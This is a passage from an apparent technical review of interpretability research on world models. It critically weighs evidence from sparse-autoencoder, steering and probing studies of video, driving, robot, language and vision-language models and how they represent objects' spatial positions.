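A measure can also depend more on the network than on the dictionary. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) scores each unit by how closely the clips that activate it resemble one another. When resemblance was measured with each network's own activations, units from VideoMAE scored about 0.97 and units from DINOv2 about 0.36. When it was measured with CLIP for both networks, both scored about 0.68.

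They also found that SAE units flicker. The average correlation between a unit's activity in one frame and its activity at the same position in the next was 0.277 for the SAE's units, compared with 0.435 for DINOv2's original activations. The SAE keeps only the 64 strongest units at each token, so a slight change in the image can push a unit out of the top 64. A unit for a hand pushing an object might be active in one frame, inactive in the next, and active again two frames later.

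Dokme and Vishwanath reduced the flicker by rewarding similar codes at the same position in consecutive frames. With a strong enough reward, the correlation reached 0.462, higher than in the original activations, so some of the stability came from the dictionary's training and not from the network. Driving adds another problem, because the same image position may show a parked car in one frame and the pavement in the next. Tao and colleagues' measure of change over time has the same limitation, since it compares fixed positions about half a second apart.

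### Two collisions avoided

The semantic scores can't show whether a driving model uses a block. To test this, Tao and colleagues looked for scenes where SimWAM's plan led to a collision in simulation, and edited blocks that had scored well for localising cars or roads. They tracked each four-second plan without letting the model replan, while other vehicles followed their recorded paths. They then repeated the selected edit twice with different initial noise for the plan.

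In the first case, which involves a box truck, the researchers mark part of the image by hand and add a direction there within block 460 at layer 15, the best block for locating cars. The edit delays the car's arrival by 0.48 seconds and increases its smallest gap to the truck from 0.15 to 1.25 metres.

In the other case, the researchers removed the whole contribution of block 952 at layer 7, which ranked third for locating roads. The car slowed down and took a slightly different path around a UPS truck, and the smallest gap grew from 0.37 to 1.79 metres. With each edit, the car avoided the collision and passed checks such as staying on the road and driving comfortably in all three runs. Restoring the original activations brought both collisions back.

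These results support the claim that changes within a single block can alter the plan. In the box-truck scene, edits along three random directions within block 460 all failed to prevent the collision, so the direction mattered too. A similar control for direction made the Meltdown results convincing.

The edits are much weaker evidence about what the blocks represent. For the box truck, the team calculated the direction on another scene by looking for small activation changes that would slow the car without moving it sideways. Because the edit was designed to slow the car, its success is little evidence that the block represents a truck ahead. The same direction also worked when the team applied it outside the truck's area. If the edit had worked by making the planner respond more strongly to the truck, it should have mattered where the team applied it.

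The evidence from the UPS truck scene is mixed. Across 122 other scenes, block 952 was more active when fewer vehicles covered the lane ahead. The correlation was 0.64, or 0.45 after the team adjusted for the drive and for how much of the image lanes, roads and vehicles took up. If the block signals a clear road, removing it could plausibly make the planner more cautious. However, one of three control edits that randomly rotated the block's contribution also avoided the collision. Removing the block only around the truck did not avoid the collision, and neither did removing it everywhere except around the truck.

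The size of the edits is another problem. Measured over all visual tokens together, the change was 10.34 times as large as the original activations for the box truck and 2.54 times for the UPS truck. If the box-truck edit is perpendicular to the original activations, it makes up about 99% of the squared length of the edited activations.

Removing a block can produce such a large change because contributions partly cancel. If one block contributes 2.54 in some direction and the others contribute −1.54, the total is 1. Removing the first leaves −1.54, which does not represent the same scene without its road. Edits this large can easily put the network into states that never occur in normal driving.

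The team also found these cases by searching. Starting from an initial shortlist of 96 blocks in SimWAM, it tried different multipliers, directions, image regions and combinations, and kept those that avoided the collision and preserved driving quality. All the scenes came from the data used to train the dictionaries. In a wider set of 16 collision cases from SimWAM and DriveLaW, the selected edits avoided the collision in 15 and passed every driving check in 10. When the team repeated the edits with new noise, only 11 cases avoided the collision in all three runs, and six passed every check each time.

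Edits to other blocks could also prevent the same collisions. With block 221 edited, the car avoided the box truck in all three runs, and with block 468 at layer 23 edited, it avoided the UPS truck in two of three. To show that the chosen blocks are special, the researchers would need to compare them with equally large edits to randomly chosen blocks. They would also need to test the fixed edits on collision scenes not used in the search, and on ordinary scenes, where it would be easy to recognise an edit that always slows the car.

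A more specific test would use distance. If block 460 represents how far away the truck is, editing the block to reduce that distance by five metres should make a car travelling at 10 metres per second brake about half a second earlier.

### Steering robots when the camera moves

Edits that transfer to new tasks are better evidence than edits selected for a single scene. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) tested such edits on three world action models, which both predict future images and choose a robot's actions. They disturbed the models by turning the camera, starting the robot's gripper in an unusual position, or adding noise to the image.

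For each disturbance, they ran a model on matched normal and disturbed inputs and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The average difference gives a direction that points from disturbed towards normal. The simplest method adds this direction to the activations with a fixed strength. Their own method, WA-LQR, instead makes the push depend on how far the activation is from a target:

push = gain × (target − current value along the direction) × direction.

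If the target is 5 and the current value is 3, the push is proportional to the gap of 2, and it falls to zero when the value reaches 5. The method calculates the gains from a linear approximation of how each layer transforms small changes, weighing the remaining gap against the size of the push.

The researchers calculated the directions on one simulated task and used them on that task and several others. The table gives the average success rates.

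| Model | Disturbance | No steering | Fixed push | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Camera turned | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy | Gripper moved | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy | Image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT | Gripper moved | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT | Image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA | Camera turned | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
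| LingBot-VA | Gripper moved | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

The main comparisons don't include random directions of the same size. This matters little for Cosmos-Policy under image noise, because a random direction is unlikely to raise success from 27% to 67%. The smaller gains are less certain, since the standard error of each average is about four or five percentage points.

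Hong and colleagues also tried to predict which models they could steer. They reduced the activations to three dimensions and measured how well a flat boundary separated normal inputs from disturbed ones. The separation was clear in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT but weak in LingBot-VA, and the gains from steering followed the same pattern. The comparison somewhat disadvantages LingBot-VA, because its tests used task groups the researchers had chosen for Cosmos-Policy. But steering didn't reliably help LingBot-VA even when the direction came from the same task.

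A direction that helps when the camera has turned might only mark the image as unfamiliar, whatever the cause, rather than represent the camera's pose. If it represents the turn, turning the camera the other way should reverse the correction, and turning it twice as far should require a larger one.

LingBot-VA generates future images before it chooses an action, and its SAE features suggest that it contains a good deal of information about the future. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) trained SAEs on seven robot models and sorted the features into memorised, reactive and predictive ones. Predictive structure was clearest in LingBot-VA, the only model of its type in the comparison. One measure compares a feature's direction with the model's later activations, so a feature for a cup that stays on the table could score well without predicting anything. A model that generates future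 images also has activations devoted to them, which makes predictive features easier to find. Even if LingBot-VA does represent the future more clearly than the other models, it was no easier to steer.

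## Language and vision-language models that reason about space

Language models and vision-language models answer questions about a scene with a short list of words, such as "left" and "right". Researchers can therefore measure an edit's effect from the probabilities of those words, without a depth map or a trained probe. With driving and robot models, which act on a scene, they can measure the change in a plan or movement.

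### Spatial directions in a text-only model

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters. They filled one template with 61 object names and six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind), giving sentences such as "The cup is above the table." They recorded the activation at the last word of each sentence and trained linear probes to predict the relation from it.

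The probes were 100% accurate at all three layers tested, including on objects held out from training. But each sentence states the relation, so a probe only has to detect which relation word came earlier. The relationships between the probe directions are more informative. If the directions behave like displacements in space, the one for "left" should be the reverse of the one for "right", and the one for "above and to the right" should be the sum of those for "above" and "right".

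The fit was loose in the full activation space. At layer 24, the directions for left and right were about 15 degrees from being exact opposites, those for above and below were 63 degrees off, and those for in front and behind were 84 degrees off, or almost perpendicular. The sums for the four diagonal relations were on average 66.7 degrees from the diagonals' own directions. At that angle, a sum accounts for only about 16% (cos² 66.7°) of the squared length of the diagonal's own direction.

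Tehenan and colleagues got much cleaner results after principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions along which the relations vary most. The average error of the sums fell to 6.0 degrees for the flat diagonals and ranged from 4 to 34 degrees for diagonals that could also involve depth. The model may well have a small subspace where relations combine by addition, but the analysis tends to produce a neat arrangement because it selects the directions that separate the relations.

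Additive activations are also weak evidence of geometry. The phrase "above and to the right" contains both "above" and "right", so an activation that only recorded which words had appeared would also look like a sum. Non-spatial phrases such as "red and wooden" would be a useful comparison. Real displacements also have lengths and can be combined. If a cup is two metres to the left of a table and a lamp is one metre to the right of it, the lamp is three metres to the right of the cup. The study includes no distances and doesn't test this kind of inference.

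To test whether these directions affect the model's answers, the researchers added one relation's direction to the activation just before the model answered where an object was. In 100 trials per relation, the model gave the steered answer every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79 times for "right", 62 times for "in front" and 5 times for "behind". The overall success rate was 74.3%. They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but that can't explain why "behind", a single word, had the lowest success rate.

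They report no comparison with random directions. Because the edit comes immediately before the answer, it could also raise the probability of the word "above" without moving the cup in any internal scene. A better test would move the cup above the table and then ask where the table is. A model that uses the direction to represent the cup's position should answer "below".

### Mazes with a complete list of connections

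For *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with about 19 million parameters on grid mazes of up to seven by seven cells. The input lists every pair of connected cells in random order, with a semicolon after each pair, followed by a start and a goal. The model then writes the shortest path one cell at a time. A whole path is harder to change by promoting one word than a one-word answer is.

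The two models studied, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. Stan adds a learned vector for each position in the text. Terry uses rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position.

Both models gather the information about each connection at the semicolon that follows it. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight attention heads and all four of Terry's attend from the semicolon to the two cells just before it. Two of Stan's heads split the cells between them like the colours of a chessboard. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so each head can copy one end of a connection.

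Spies and colleagues then trained SAEs on the residual stream after this layer and used decision trees to find the units that predicted each connection. Terry had one unit per connection. Stan had a specific unit for each connection plus a general one at semicolons. They also replaced individual heads' outputs with their averages from mazes without a given connection. The unit for that connection responded when the replaced head was one that the attention patterns had implicated, so two independent methods found the same representation.

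Switching on the unit for a missing connection could make Terry draw a path through a wall. Across 200 examples per connection, switching units on changed the path more reliably than switching them off. In Stan, switching units on worked 35% of the time, and switching them off never worked. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence.

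A simpler explanation is that switching a unit on writes the new connection at every semicolon in the text, while switching it off removes the connection only from the one place where it appeared. Stan's failures are even weaker evidence about the unit, as the researchers explain, because the mazes in that test listed more connections than Stan had seen in training and it couldn't solve them anyway. Stan could sometimes use an extra connection inserted into its activations, even though it failed when the text listed the extra connection.

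This is good evidence that the models use an internal map of connections, but the map need not be spatial. Renaming the cells at random would leave the same connections from start to goal, so a model can solve the maze without representing distances or angles.

### How an object's name gets a position

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into visual tokens, and a language model processes them together with the question. If the question mentions a dog, the language model's activations at the word "dog" are a convenient place to look for the dog's position, because the dog's image is spread over many patches.

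Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, extracted the vectors they call spatial IDs from such words in 11 models. They placed rendered objects at each position (i, j) of a four-by-four grid, asked whether the object was present, and recorded the activation h of its name. Then, averaging over objects,

ID(i, j) = average of [h(object at i, j) − mean h for that object over all positions].

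The subtraction removes what is specific to a dog or a bottle and leaves what the position contributes. The resulting vectors formed a rough grid that matched the picture.

To find out when the model uses the object words' activations, researchers ran it on an image and its mirror image and swapped parts of the activations between the two runs. Swapping the visual tokens in early layers changed the answer, as did swapping all the text tokens in later layers. Swapping only the object words had an effect in a narrow band of layers in between. This suggests that the model copies the objects' positions into the words' activations and then compares those activations.

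They also added spatial IDs to try to reverse the models' answers about real photographs. The median share of answers reversed across the models was 64.6%, compared with 29.5% for noise vectors of the same size. The noise result is high partly because a question with only two possible answers is easy to flip. The edits may also have been large, since the steering procedure scales each ID to five times the length of the activation it changes.

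*Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) used tighter controls and compared images with text. The researchers showed three vision-language models simple scenes with two or three shapes, either as pictures or as written descriptions, and gave the same descriptions to the models' underlying language models. They edited the words in the question so that the two objects appeared to have traded places. The table shows how often the answer flipped at the most effective layer.

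| Input | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 75.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Description, same model | 53.6% | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| Description, language model alone | 47.4% | 65.1% | 46.4% |

Random directions of equal size, directions from shuffled labels and directions for the other axis all had much weaker effects. Changing the comparison by editing an object's position is also better evidence than steering the answer word directly. The method works without a picture, so the language model's way of comparing positions probably doesn't depend on vision, although the model still needs a source for the positions themselves.

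### Left and right come mainly from the image encoder

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, traced an object's position back to the visual tokens. They used images with three objects in a row and trained probes on the objects' tokens to predict which came first, second and third. When they applied the probes to the rest of the image, the predictions formed vertical strips, so even the tokens for empty background above and below an object encoded its place in the order.

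In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping only the tokens of the left and right objects with those from another image didn't reliably change the answer. Swapping these background strips as well reliably changed it in every layer up to about layer 24, so most of the signal was outside the object tokens.

The language model also has a backup way to work out the objects' order. The team replaced each object's tokens with ones from an image where the object stood alone in the middle, and the background tokens with ones from an empty image. Accuracy dropped but stayed above chance (one in three). Under these conditions, swapping only the objects' tokens in the middle layers did change the answer, so the language model had apparently worked out the order itself.

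Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, identified the part of the encoder's input that supplies the order. The encoder gives each patch a position code for its row and column. The researchers left every pixel alone and replaced column w of W columns (counting from 0) with

w′ = W − 1 − w,

which tells the encoder that a patch on the far left is on the far right. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B, this gave the same answer as actually flipping the image on 84% to 93% of left–right questions. The models' original answers matched the flipped-image answers on only 6% to 20%. Mirroring the language model's own horizontal position codes changed at most 2.8% of the answers that had correctly followed the image in both orientations.

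When a question has only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes the answer produces the one expected from mirroring, so the researchers also shuffled the columns at random. Shuffles that reversed the order of the two objects changed the answer 19 to 31 percentage points more often than shuffles that preserved it. The order-preserving shuffles still changed 17% to 44% of answers, so part of the mirroring effect comes from disruption alone. A benchmark with four options gave clearer evidence that the effect is directional, because 72% to 95% of answers moved to the opposite side rather than to "on" or "under".

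*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports that patching any single encoder head recovered almost none of the correct answer, while patching any one of several heads in the middle and late layers of the language model recovered a good deal of it. The encoder could still supply position if it spreads that information over many heads and tokens, so that no single head is essential. In one model, Ministral, six of the ten most influential heads were the same for left–right, above–below and front–behind, so those heads may select or report an answer rather than compute a particular spatial relation.

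### Depth on a flat grid

Kang and colleagues' grid has horizontal and vertical axes but no depth axis. In LLaVA-1.5, moving an object's spatial ID upwards made the model more likely to answer "above" and also "front". The model seems to use height in the picture as a proxy for depth, but it is unclear whether higher means nearer or farther, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the word vector for "above" lies near the one for "front" or the one for "behind".

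*Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) compares what a linear probe can read from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with what the model answers when it has two choices.

| Relation | Probe accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left–right | 84.9% | 81.3% |
| Above–below | 94.1% | 58.5% |
| Front–behind | 77.2% | 30.7% |

The model was least accurate on depth, even though a probe could decode it fairly well. A model that ignored depth would be right about half the time, so the model's 30.7% accuracy suggests that it uses something related to depth but reports it the wrong way round. Asking which object was closer to the camera didn't fix this. The probe may have relied on the objects' heights in the picture rather than distance.

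Cui, Yang and colleagues tested that cue, that objects higher in a photograph are usually further away, in the same model. Mirroring the encoder's row codes changed 43.9% of answers to depth questions, while mirroring the column codes changed 19.7%. Row mirroring changed 51.0% of the answers that had followed the height rule and 17.2% of those that had gone against it. Shuffling the row codes at random pushed answers in the same direction as mirroring them did. The model therefore needs an intact height code to apply the rule, but mirroring the code doesn't specifically reverse the rule.

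The rule gives the right answer to about 85% of the benchmark questions where it makes a clear prediction, and the model's answers follow it about as often. A model could therefore score well on this benchmark without estimating distances. The model follows the rule in the correct direction here, which makes the reversed answers in *Decodable Is Not Grounded* harder to explain. The two tests use different questions and images, and nobody appears to have run both on the same set.

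### Do errors start in the encoder, the transfer or the reasoning?

Kang and colleagues used spatial IDs to locate the source of mistakes in LLaVA-1.5 and Llama-3.2 Vision. In both models, wrong answers tended to occur when the object words carried wrong positions, so the later reasoning seemed to follow those positions. They then blurred either the object or other parts of the image. When LLaVA was wrong, its answers depended relatively more on the other parts, which suggests that its encoder had failed to find the object. Llama showed no such difference, so they attribute its errors to the transfer from visual tokens to words. The diagnosis for Llama rests on a null result, and they call both diagnoses preliminary.

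Later reasoning matters too. Cui, Yang and colleagues swapped the two objects in questions that three models had answered wrongly, turning "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" into "Is the plate to the left of the cup?" The answer should reverse, but for 64% to 93% of the errors, depending on the model and axis, it stayed the same. The model may have failed to register which object the question was about, misjudged an object's position, or answered from the cup's position in the picture without using the plate's.

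Song and colleagues compared the activation of an object's name when the question asked about that object and when the object was only the point of reference. The difference gave them a direction that distinguishes the two roles. Strengthening it made all three models more consistent when the objects swapped roles, on both photographs and text. The gains on photographs were small, from 70.6% to 73.9% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 69.1% to 72.3% for Pixtral. Confusion about roles therefore explains some errors, but most remained after this edit.

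SpatialLadder is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra spatial training. When Cui, Yang and colleagues combined the original encoder with SpatialLadder's language model, they recovered all of SpatialLadder's improvement on left–right and above–below questions. Combining SpatialLadder's encoder with the original language model gave accuracy 4.1 points below the original model's. The extra training seems to have improved how the language model used information that the encoder already supplied. However, some of the drop in accuracy could come from joining two parts that no longer work well together.

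Cui, Prakash and colleagues instead edited the encoder's output by adding the directions of their position probes to every visual token. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors on natural photographs, compared with 13.1% for random directions. They chose the strength of the edit separately for each image in this comparison, but report that the gains persist when they choose it using other images.

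Why this works is less clear. As the researchers describe the edit, every visual token receives the same added vectors, so the edit contains no information about where an object is. It may make later layers more sensitive to position information that is already there. Probes for the horizontal axis corrected vertical errors nearly as well as vertical probes did (33% against 35%). The researchers take this as evidence of a shared code for order, but it also means that correcting a front–behind error with this method doesn't show that the model represents depth.

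### Are these representations three-dimensional?

Familiar interpretability methods work well on these models because each object and relation has a word in the text, and each answer has a probability. A reconstruction model has no such labels for the thousands of surface points in a room.

One-word answers make these tests coarse. "Left" is correct whether the chair is ten centimetres or ten metres to the left, so we can't tell from a flipped answer whether an edit moved the chair by the correct amount. Song and colleagues' interventions covered only left, right, above and below, which are all relations on a flat picture. Tehenan and colleagues included front and behind, but only as words, without distances. The causal results are good evidence that models bind objects to positions and use those positions, but a model with only a flat map could produce most of these results.

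A change of viewpoint would be a more demanding test. Suppose a chair stands three metres straight ahead of the camera, and a table stands one metre to the right of that line, either four or six metres ahead. In both scenes, the table is behind the chair and to its right. The camera then moves two metres to the left without turning. An object's horizontal position in the image is proportional to X/Z, its sideways position divided by its distance ahead of the camera. After the move, this ratio is 2/3 for the chair and either 3/4 or 3/6 for the table. The nearer table therefore still appears to the right of the chair, but the further one appears to its left.

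A list of relations would be identical for the two scenes, so a model that stored only that list couldn't give different answers for them. If a model represents the table's distance, editing its activations to change that distance from four metres to six should reverse its answer about the new viewpoint but not its answer about the original one. None of these studies has tried such an edit.
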